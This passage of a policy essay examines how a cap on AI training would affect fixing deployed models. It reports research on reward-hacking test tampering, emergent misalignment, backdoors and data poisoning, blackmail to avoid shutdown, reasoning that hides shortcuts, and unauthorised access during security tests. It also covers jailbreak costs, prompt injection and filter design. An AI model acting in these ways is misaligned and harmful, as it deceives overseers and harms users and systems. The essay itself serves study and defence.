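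The cap could also slow the research. Each of the pretraining runs by Tice and colleagues took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a team would need the inspectors' approval to repeat them under the treaty.

### Who decides what needs correcting

Almost anyone would call some biases errors, such as when two people send the same message in different dialects and a model rates one of them less intelligent. A landlord who relies on such ratings may break the law. Developers can test whether they have fixed the bias by comparing the model's scores for the two versions, which should match.

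There is no such test for a model's stance on immigration. Neutrality is a choice, and a person who thinks one side is plainly right will see a neutral answer as evasive. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training on documents meant to make a model care about animals, and presents evidence that such documents instil values especially robustly. Some people would call this training a correction and others would call it propaganda.

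At present, a model's values are chosen by its developer and the people who write the developer's training examples and ratings. Customers who dislike the result can wait for a competitor's next model. Under a low cap they might wait for decades, so it would matter much more who could change the values of existing models.

There are good reasons to leave those values alone. People who consult a model every day, and institutions that build it into their work, need to know how it will behave. A company or government that can retrain a popular model can also change the advice that millions of people get, perhaps without telling them. Retraining also has side effects, as the attempt to fix Llama's dialect bias showed, and known faults may be easier to manage than faults that change every quarter.

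The case for revising a model's values is stronger under a long cap, because social attitudes change. Hofmann and colleagues compared their models with surveys of American stereotypes about African Americans from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. The human answers became more favourable over time, but the models' hidden associations were closest to the 1933 answers and even more negative. Few people would want a model with the attitudes of 1933 to advise judges in 2012, however predictable it was. Researchers also discover faults late, as when Hofmann and colleagues measured GPT-3.5's prejudice after millions of people were already using it.

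A reasonable compromise would be to correct demonstrable errors as soon as someone finds them, and to change contested values rarely and in public. Users could choose for themselves where a prompt is enough to change the model's behavior. However, the treaty's approval rules could still give governments an unintended say over a model's values. If a deeper change to a very large model needed approval, the United States or China could block it because it disliked the new values, for example in how the model discussed Taiwan.

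## Alignment defects that survive further training

An alignment defect is harder to correct than a dialect bias, mainly because the developer may not know it exists. Hofmann and colleagues could measure prejudice by giving a model the same message in two dialects and comparing its answers. No comparison that simple works for a tendency to cheat when a grader probably won't notice. Someone has to catch the model cheating first, and even after training on the cases they caught, the model may still cheat in others.

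Take the coding assistant that rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program. Suppose a grader gives one point when the test passes. If it catches the model tampering, which it does in a share d of cases, it withholds that point and deducts c points as well. If honest work succeeds with probability s, tampering earns more on average whenever:

d < (1 − s) / (1 + c)

If honest work on a hard task succeeds one time in ten, success earns one point, and detected tampering loses half a point, tampering earns more on average than honest work unless the grader catches at least 60% of it. The developer can increase the penalty or improve the grader. But a grader will catch some kinds of tampering much more often than others, so training may eliminate the obvious kinds and reinforce the rest. The developer would see fewer detected cases whether training had eliminated all tampering or only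 the obvious kinds.

### Defects that training removed

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is the alignment defect that researchers understand best and one of the easiest to remove. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

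The researchers then tried to reverse the effect in a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score on 44 test questions fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5%. If each example was 500 tokens long, the secure-code repair would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in a model with 100 billion active parameters. The draft treaty's threshold for approval is more than 250,000 times higher.

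Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out why so little training was enough. It splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features before and after the bad training and found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most powerful one responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the damaged versions behave better. The researchers propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including bad ones, and that narrow bad training strengthens a bad one. If so, a few good examples would be enough because they only have to weaken that character again.

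Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Adjusting a feature changes the model's activity while it runs, but not its weights, so a limit on training wouldn't apply. The villain persona therefore remains in the weights, and later training could bring it out again.

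Wang and colleagues warn that light fine-tuning won't fix every kind of misbehaviour. In a broader set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice had lost its general malice, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers also had an easy case, because they already knew about the defect, an automated grader could recognise it, and they had a copy of the model from just before the damage. A developer who discovers a defect in the sixth year of a cap might have none of these advantages.

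Training for good behaviour in general might correct defects that nobody has found yet. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering, that called for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They devoted 5% of a reinforcement learning run to these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

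The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and safety, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health and the tests were all about other subjects. The table shows four of the 19 results, on a scale where higher is better and 1 is perfect.

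| Test | Ordinary training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be chance, but the other three are significant. It's impressive that conversations about health reduced cheating in code at all, but with a score of 0.400 on the coding test, the cheating is far from eliminated.

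When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the one with the extra conversations kept more of its good behaviour. They say they need further work to find out why.

A good result on one alignment test is weak evidence of good results on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, and the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107. A model that rarely flatters its users could therefore still cheat on programming tasks. Developers need to run a wide range of tests to learn what a repair has done, and those tests can cover only the problems that somebody has thought of.

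AI systems can now do much of the repair work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on ten categories of alignment failure, such as deception and violations of privacy. For each category, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, trained models, and found a fix that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. So a shortage of researchers need not prevent companies from maintaining old models under a cap.

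But Anthropic cautions that such benchmarks are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. For a model in service for twenty years, that is the most important test, because its developer will keep retraining it for other reasons.

### Clean tests and remaining defects

Training on a known failure can fix it but leave related failures in place. Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar artificial scenarios, and the blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that in situations very different from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models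 did.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that explained the reasons for good behaviour. They used examples of advice on difficult ethical questions, and documents about Anthropic's constitution together with stories about well-behaved AI systems. The documents and stories reduced this kind of misbehaviour by more than a factor of three. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also reduced it substantially by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trained models on documents about their intended rules. A developer needs the base model for this added stage and has to repeat the post-training afterwards, as with the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues tested.

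In 2024, an Anthropic-led paper called *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training could leave a deliberately planted behaviour in place. Later work showed that something similar can happen without anyone intending it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model still misbehaved in certain contexts after training with human feedback.

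Dubiński and colleagues tested the kind of repair that had worked well for Wang and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the prompts resembled the insecure-code training data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions, whereas an unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

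The repair removed most of the problem, leaving a low rate of 0.41%. The researchers found much higher rates when they mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training, which is closer to what happens when a few bad examples slip into a developer's data. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22.3% of those that resembled the bad data. For GPT-4.1, the rate on questions resembling the bad data was 31.2%.

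The cue that triggers the behaviour can be harmless. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, and the 20% that were harmful were all for fish. The model answered ordinary questions properly. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial. They think the repairs may still be worth making, because they also reduce misbehaviour when the cue is present. But their results suggest that the 0.1% reported by Wang and colleagues makes the repair look more complete than it was, since the tests that produced it were not designed to look for cues.

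A bit of arithmetic shows how hard such a defect is to find by testing alone. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate p when a certain cue is present, and a share q of the test prompts happen to contain that cue. To have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once, testers need about this many answers:

n ≈ 3 / (p × q)

With p at 0.41% and the cue in every prompt, about 730 answers are enough. If only one prompt in 10,000 contains the cue, testers need about 7.3 million. Generating that many 1,000-token answers with a model that has 100 billion active parameters would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. All of this compute would be inference, so a training cap would still allow plenty of this kind of search. But the formula assumes that the grader recognises bad answers and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

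Some defects persist even after their developer has publicly described them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in its safety reports on earlier models.

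So the further training behind at least one new release had not removed those problems. They aren't confined to one company either. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies of misbehaviour, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, by frontier models from several developers. A cap that took effect that summer would have left in use models with serious defects that their developers knew about but could not yet reliably remove.

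### When training hides the signs

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. A model that is about to take a shortcut often writes this in its reasoning. Penalising the model for writing such things can make the reasoning less informative without improving the behaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In this run, the pressure against reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning. Anyone who looked only at that figure would have thought the training was working.

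Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, a much smaller decline than the 61% drop.

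Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But this was one small run, and the exact percentages probably won't apply to other models.

Penalties on a model's internal activity can fail in a similar way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses two published methods that penalise internal signs of misalignment during training. Both soon stopped working because training produced another internal route to the same behaviour, in one case by the second pass through the data. The paper's own method blocks the relevant activity completely instead of penalising it, and the misbehaviour did not return on a second pass. This is encouraging, but two passes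 are a short trial for a model that may go through dozens of repairs.

The risk of hiding a defect is more serious under a low cap. Today, a developer who has made a model's reasoning uninformative can correct the mistake in the next model. Under a cap that prevents replacement, the developer would have to return to weights saved before the bad training and redo every later repair. That is feasible if the developer has kept those weights and notices the problem. If the signs of a defect fade slowly over ten years of small corrections, it may be hard to tell which saved copy to use.

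### What researchers can see inside a model

If a model's behaviour and written reasoning can both mislead, researchers need interpretability, the direct study of the model's internal activity. This need is growing, as two recent findings show. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A cap at the end of 2026 would therefore keep in use models that are harder to monitor through their written reasoning than those a cap one year earlier would have kept.

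Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus mainly on fully explaining how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some monitors for deployed models on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

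One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal activity.

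During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the test. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and they sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data. However, the tool's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and the researchers used other methods to confirm its findings.

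Internal evidence can also appear before any misbehaviour does. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into GPT-4o's training data, the feature for toxic characters became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The same feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but also scored 0%. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew which feature to watch because they had found it by studying models that misbehaved openly.

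### Whether a cap would give detection time to catch up

Interpretability tools are improving quickly. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar internal states, fits a separate estimate to each group and discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, but several years of such improvements could reveal defects that nobody can now detect.

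A training cap would help this research because the models being studied would be replaced less often. At the present pace of releases, a tool built from copies of one model soon has to be rebuilt for the next. If the same models stayed in use for ten years, researchers could map them in far more detail and follow up every strange result. Explaining a model completely might become a reasonable goal again. Lindsey's team set that goal aside partly because current models need attention now. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical work, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

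The importance of this research depends on how bad the remaining defects are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) describes most models of the time as "pretty well aligned" and is much more worried about future ones. On that view, a cap would keep models with tolerable faults in service and prevent the ones that could do real damage. But evhub, who works at Anthropic, wrote this in November 2025, before the incidents of summer 2026 and before the release of the strongest models now in use. The alignment argument for freezing today's models is therefore weaker than it was for last year's.

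A cap could also make defects harder to detect. Building a natural language autoencoder involves training two copies of an existing model, which would probably count as further training under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a developer could train each copy on about eight billion tokens before the weight updates alone reached 10²² FLOP, the threshold for approval. The treaty does allow exemptions for safety evaluations, which ought to cover this training. Each sizeable repair to the model might also make the autoencoder less accurate, and the developer would then have to retrain it.

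Companies could use AI systems to search for defects, as Anthropic did to find fixes. Under a cap, however, the best models available to do the searching would be the same models being searched, or close relatives of them. A model prone to motivated reasoning may excuse the same fault in another model. Automated searches would probably still find many defects, but they could keep missing the same ones for as long as the models are in use.

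Time helps most with defects that leave some trace in behaviour or internal activity. Researchers can search for those more thoroughly each year, and once they find one, repairing it may take as few as the 120 examples that Wang and colleagues used. Permission to retrain the model is of little use against a defect that no one has noticed, because the developer can only train for good behaviour in general. Anyone with enough hardware can examine the internal activity of an open-weight model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published trained versions of their tool for several popular ones. Only the developer of a closed model, and people the developer gives access, can examine its internals, so the search for its defects could be limited to a few people for as long as the cap lasted.

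## Security flaws in models that stay in service

Many attackers can look for flaws without access to a model's internals. Anyone with an account can send a chatbot thousands of prompts to look for one that makes it break its developer's rules. If a model stays in service for twenty years, attackers have that long to find flaws, so it matters how well the developer can fix them without replacing the model.

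### Why patching a model differs from patching a program

Programmers can often close a security hole permanently by rewriting the faulty code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a web form and a badly written site runs it. A programmer can prevent this by making the site send commands and user data to the database separately.

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of any email or web page as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for commands. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in an email, which is called prompt injection. A developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, but its tendency to follow instructions depends on a great many weights that also make it useful.

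The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes language models as "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the agency's warning that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to reduce the risk and limit the damage instead of waiting for a complete fix.

Software patches can fail too. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete fixes in three widely used Python packages, including one in PyYAML that later let attackers run their own code. But a programmer can read the code, see why the first fix was too narrow and write a better one. A developer who has trained a model against a thousand known attacks can only estimate from tests how it will respond to a new attack.

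Developers of hosted models fix individual attacks, but similar ones tend to follow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks that government testers found in GPT-5.6 before its release, but the testers expected further work to uncover similar ones.

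### How much effort an attack takes

Those testers work for the UK AI Security Institute, which has measured how long its experts need to defeat the safeguards of leading models. They look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they have found one in every system they have tested.

The effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards has risen, at least in some cases. The UK's AI Security Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert bypassed the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this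 as an improvement between model generations.

The institute attributes the greater safety of newer models to additional layers of safeguards, including monitors that check conversations as they happen and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. Under a cap, this is more encouraging than if the gains had come from greater capability. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation). Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, also attributes the gains to investment in engineering.

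Developers can add monitors to an old model without changing its weights. But the institute attributes its 40-fold figure partly to better safety training, which does change them, so the figure doesn't show how much an old model would gain from external safeguards alone. The figure also comes from only two systems, in one of the best-defended subjects. Davies reports that breaking the same model took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

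Tests in 2026 found similarly uneven security. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every subject tested, and less than $300 was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

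These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort, and experts can do better. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

### Whether models become less secure with age

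Knowledge about how to attack a model builds up and spreads. The institute's 10-minute attack worked because someone had already published the weakness. FAR.AI found that the building blocks of some successful attacks were on public forums and code repositories and could be found in about fifteen minutes. If a model never changed, attackers would have a growing collection of such material to use against it.

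Defenders learn as well, though, and some attacks would work on a replacement model anyway. A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose attackers find *a* new weaknesses each year, the developer learns of a share *f* and fixes them, and a share *c* of the remaining weaknesses still works a year later. The number of working attacks at the end of year *t* is:

S(t) = c × S(t − 1) + a × (1 − f)

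If attackers find 20 weaknesses a year and the developer fixes 95% of them, one new weakness a year stays open. If the model stays in service and changes only through those fixes, the open weaknesses accumulate, and attackers can use ten of them after ten years. If the developer instead replaces the model every year and half of the open weaknesses carry over each time, the number levels off at two. If 90% carry over, attackers can use between six and seven after ten years.

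The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two opposing effects of carry-over. Attackers can practise on one model and use what they learn on another. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems. But if most weaknesses carry over, new models would have them too, so a cap that prevents replacement does less additional harm. FAR.AI's results suggest that carry-over depends on defences, since the same toolkit broke two models easily and failed against two others.

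How many flaws developers fix depends partly on whether anyone reports them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no way to report a flaw, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks in their policies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute have suggested that rewarding people who report flaws could help, as it does for ordinary software. Companies could improve reporting under any training cap because doing so requires no training compute.

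Researchers could test directly whether age matters by attacking the same hosted model every year with the same budget while its developer maintained only the external safeguards. If the cost of breaking the model fell, attackers would be learning faster than defenders. If the cost rose, age alone would not be a good reason to replace the model. The measurements from FAR.AI and the institute compare different models, so they can't show whether age matters.

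The argument about age is much stronger for copies of open weights, because *f* is close to zero. The developer doesn't host these copies, so it can't patch them. A careful owner can install a corrected version, but an attacker will keep using the old one. The UK AI Security Institute notes that cheap techniques can remove a model's trained refusals, and Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

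At present, such copies fall behind the frontier as better models appear. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A cap could hold that gap roughly constant for decades, so attackers would keep access to models close to the best that defenders have.

Attackers could also get better results from the same weights. The institute raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving its instructions and tools, without any training. The best setup reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one needed.

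### Backdoors planted through training data

Attackers introduce some flaws deliberately. Developers collect much of their pretraining data from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker can try to plant a backdoor by publishing documents in which an unusual phrase, the trigger, always comes before some unwanted behaviour.

Researchers used to measure the threat of data poisoning by the percentage of training data an attacker would have to control, which suggested that large models were safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to try to make the models write gibberish after a trigger.

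One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked reliably at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, an attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the researchers increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

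Frontier models are much bigger than the ones in this experiment, the largest of which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to pretrain, a five-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex backdoors might need more data. Still, the trend does not suggest that size alone protects a model.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10¹⁴ possibilities. Trying each one once on a model with 100 billion active parameters, and generating a 100-token answer each time, would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 25 times the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

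Later training can remove some backdoors even if the developer never finds the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers almost eliminated it. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

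A repair this small would fit under any of the proposed FLOP limits, so developers under a cap could still make it. However, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove and trained against it directly. A developer who doesn't know whether a backdoor leaks files or inserts bugs would have to guess what to train against. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. One group found that backdoors that produce gibberish survived post-training, but those that bypass refusals mostly did not. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, planted behaviours were more likely to persist in larger models.

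Repairs also create new opportunities for poisoning. A developer who refreshes an old model with recent web text every year has to screen that text each time, because a few hundred malicious documents could be enough to poison the model. Developers can reduce this risk by checking where their data comes from. If they discover a trigger in an existing model, they can block it with a simple text filter, without retraining the model.

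### Filters on requests and answers

Most filters have to recognise more than a fixed phrase, so developers often build them from smaller AI models that read each conversation and stop it if they detect forbidden material. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first published system of this kind added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on a sample of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

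A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a much cheaper version. It begins with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the guarded model produces anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter model with 4 billion parameters. When the probe finds something suspicious, which happened in about 5.5% of real traffic, a separate filter also examines the conversation. The system then combines their scores:

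final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

The new system refused only 0.05% of real traffic and used 3.5% as much compute as the older design. If the older design added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the new one adds less than 1%.

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows how many attacks got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

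| Filter system | Guarded model | Compute (older system = 100) | Successful attacks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter reading request and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a filter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

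Two of the systems guarded the same model, Claude Opus 4. The later one allowed successful attacks at almost the same rate but used less than a fifth of the compute. Since both guarded the same model, the reduction came from the filters. Developers could improve the filters around an old model in the same way under a cap.

The evidence that the newest system is also the most secure is weaker. Its attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and succeeded once. With a single success, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 28 per million attempts, above the 19 per million measured for the oldest system. Better evidence of its security is that nobody got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

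An attack that evades a filter may still make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that disguise requests and answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other.

Filters work only on the subjects their developers train them to recognise. A filter weaker than the model it guards can also miss content that the model can interpret. Experts outside Anthropic's reward programme broke the two-filter system with automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Filters will therefore need regular updates for as long as the model stays in service.

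### Whether training a filter counts under a cap

Updating a filter usually means training it, which would count as a training run under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Anthropic made its recent filters by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, so if that model predated the treaty, the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply.

In practice, the limit would hardly affect filter training. Training a filter with 4 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes 6 × 4 × 10⁹ × 10⁹, or 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the developer could use 400 times as much without approval. The treaty would also allow the developer to pretrain a new filter model of that size. Doing so on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the 10²⁴ limit for new models. This is useful because some of the savings in Anthropic's filters came from newer small models.

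Other caps might treat the training of filters differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether compute thresholds should include post-training or the compute used to run a model. Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss would not restrict filters unless its "other measurements" covered them. But the AI Futures Project's simplest option, which reserves all compute for customers, would prevent companies from training new filters unless regulators made an exception. Companies could probably keep running their existing filters as part of the service.

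### Instructions and current information

Standing instructions are the easiest safeguard to change. A developer can add a rule about a newly discovered scam to every conversation within minutes. Reading 1,000 tokens of instructions takes about as much compute as writing a 1,000-token answer, though developers can store and reuse much of the calculation for the instructions. But the model reads these rules in the same sequence as an attacker's text, so it may follow the attacker instead.

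An old model also needs current information to give secure advice. Li and colleagues found that programming knowledge ages quickly, so a coding assistant may recommend a library in which someone has since discovered a serious flaw. If the system first retrieves a current list of known flaws, the assistant can warn the user. Retrieval adds compute, since reading 5,000 tokens of retrieved text takes about as much as writing five 1,000-token answers. The retrieved text may also contain a prompt injection, so retrieval works best with sources the company controls or trusts.

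### Limits on access and human review

Access limits don't rely on the model's judgement. An email assistant that can read messages but has no permission to send files can't forward private documents, even if a stranger's message instructs it to. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the agency recommends fixed rules of this kind. A model processing text from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. Such limits would work as well on a twenty-year-old model as on a new one, but they make the assistant less useful, since some customers want it to send files.

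The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that some of its agents had acted against real people and systems during cyber tests. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included tighter controls on internet access and monitoring during each run. None of this required retraining the agents, but the institute had to pause its riskiest cyber tests while it made the changes, and it resumed most of its testing only around the start of October.

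Human review helped limit the damage. The UK AI Security Institute stopped every run within an hour of the first alert. Experts and automated scans then examined 122 runs and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of them. The review took hours to days and could not undo what the agents had already done. Requiring a person to approve an action beforehand can prevent such harm, but it slows the agent.

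A popular service cannot check everything by hand. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion exchanges a day and its filter stops 0.05% of them. Reviewing those 500,000 exchanges at two minutes each would take more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. Most companies would have to save human review for a small number of serious cases, such as large payments or changes to critical software, and rely on filters and access limits for the rest.

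## What reliance on a few unchanging models does to society

Filters and access limits can restrict what a model does, but they don't reduce people's dependence on it. People who have organised their work or private lives around a model may resist any change to it, even a correction. Institutions that use the same model also tend to make the same mistakes.

### How dependence on a model forms

Dependence on a model often begins with the software built around it. Suppose an insurer uses a model to read accident reports and fill in claims forms. Its programmers adjust the instructions until the answers are in the right format, then write code that expects that format. A newer model may be better overall but leave a field blank when it is unsure, so the programmers have to retest the whole system before they switch. OpenAI gives such organisations only a limited period to keep using an older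 model, according to its help page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

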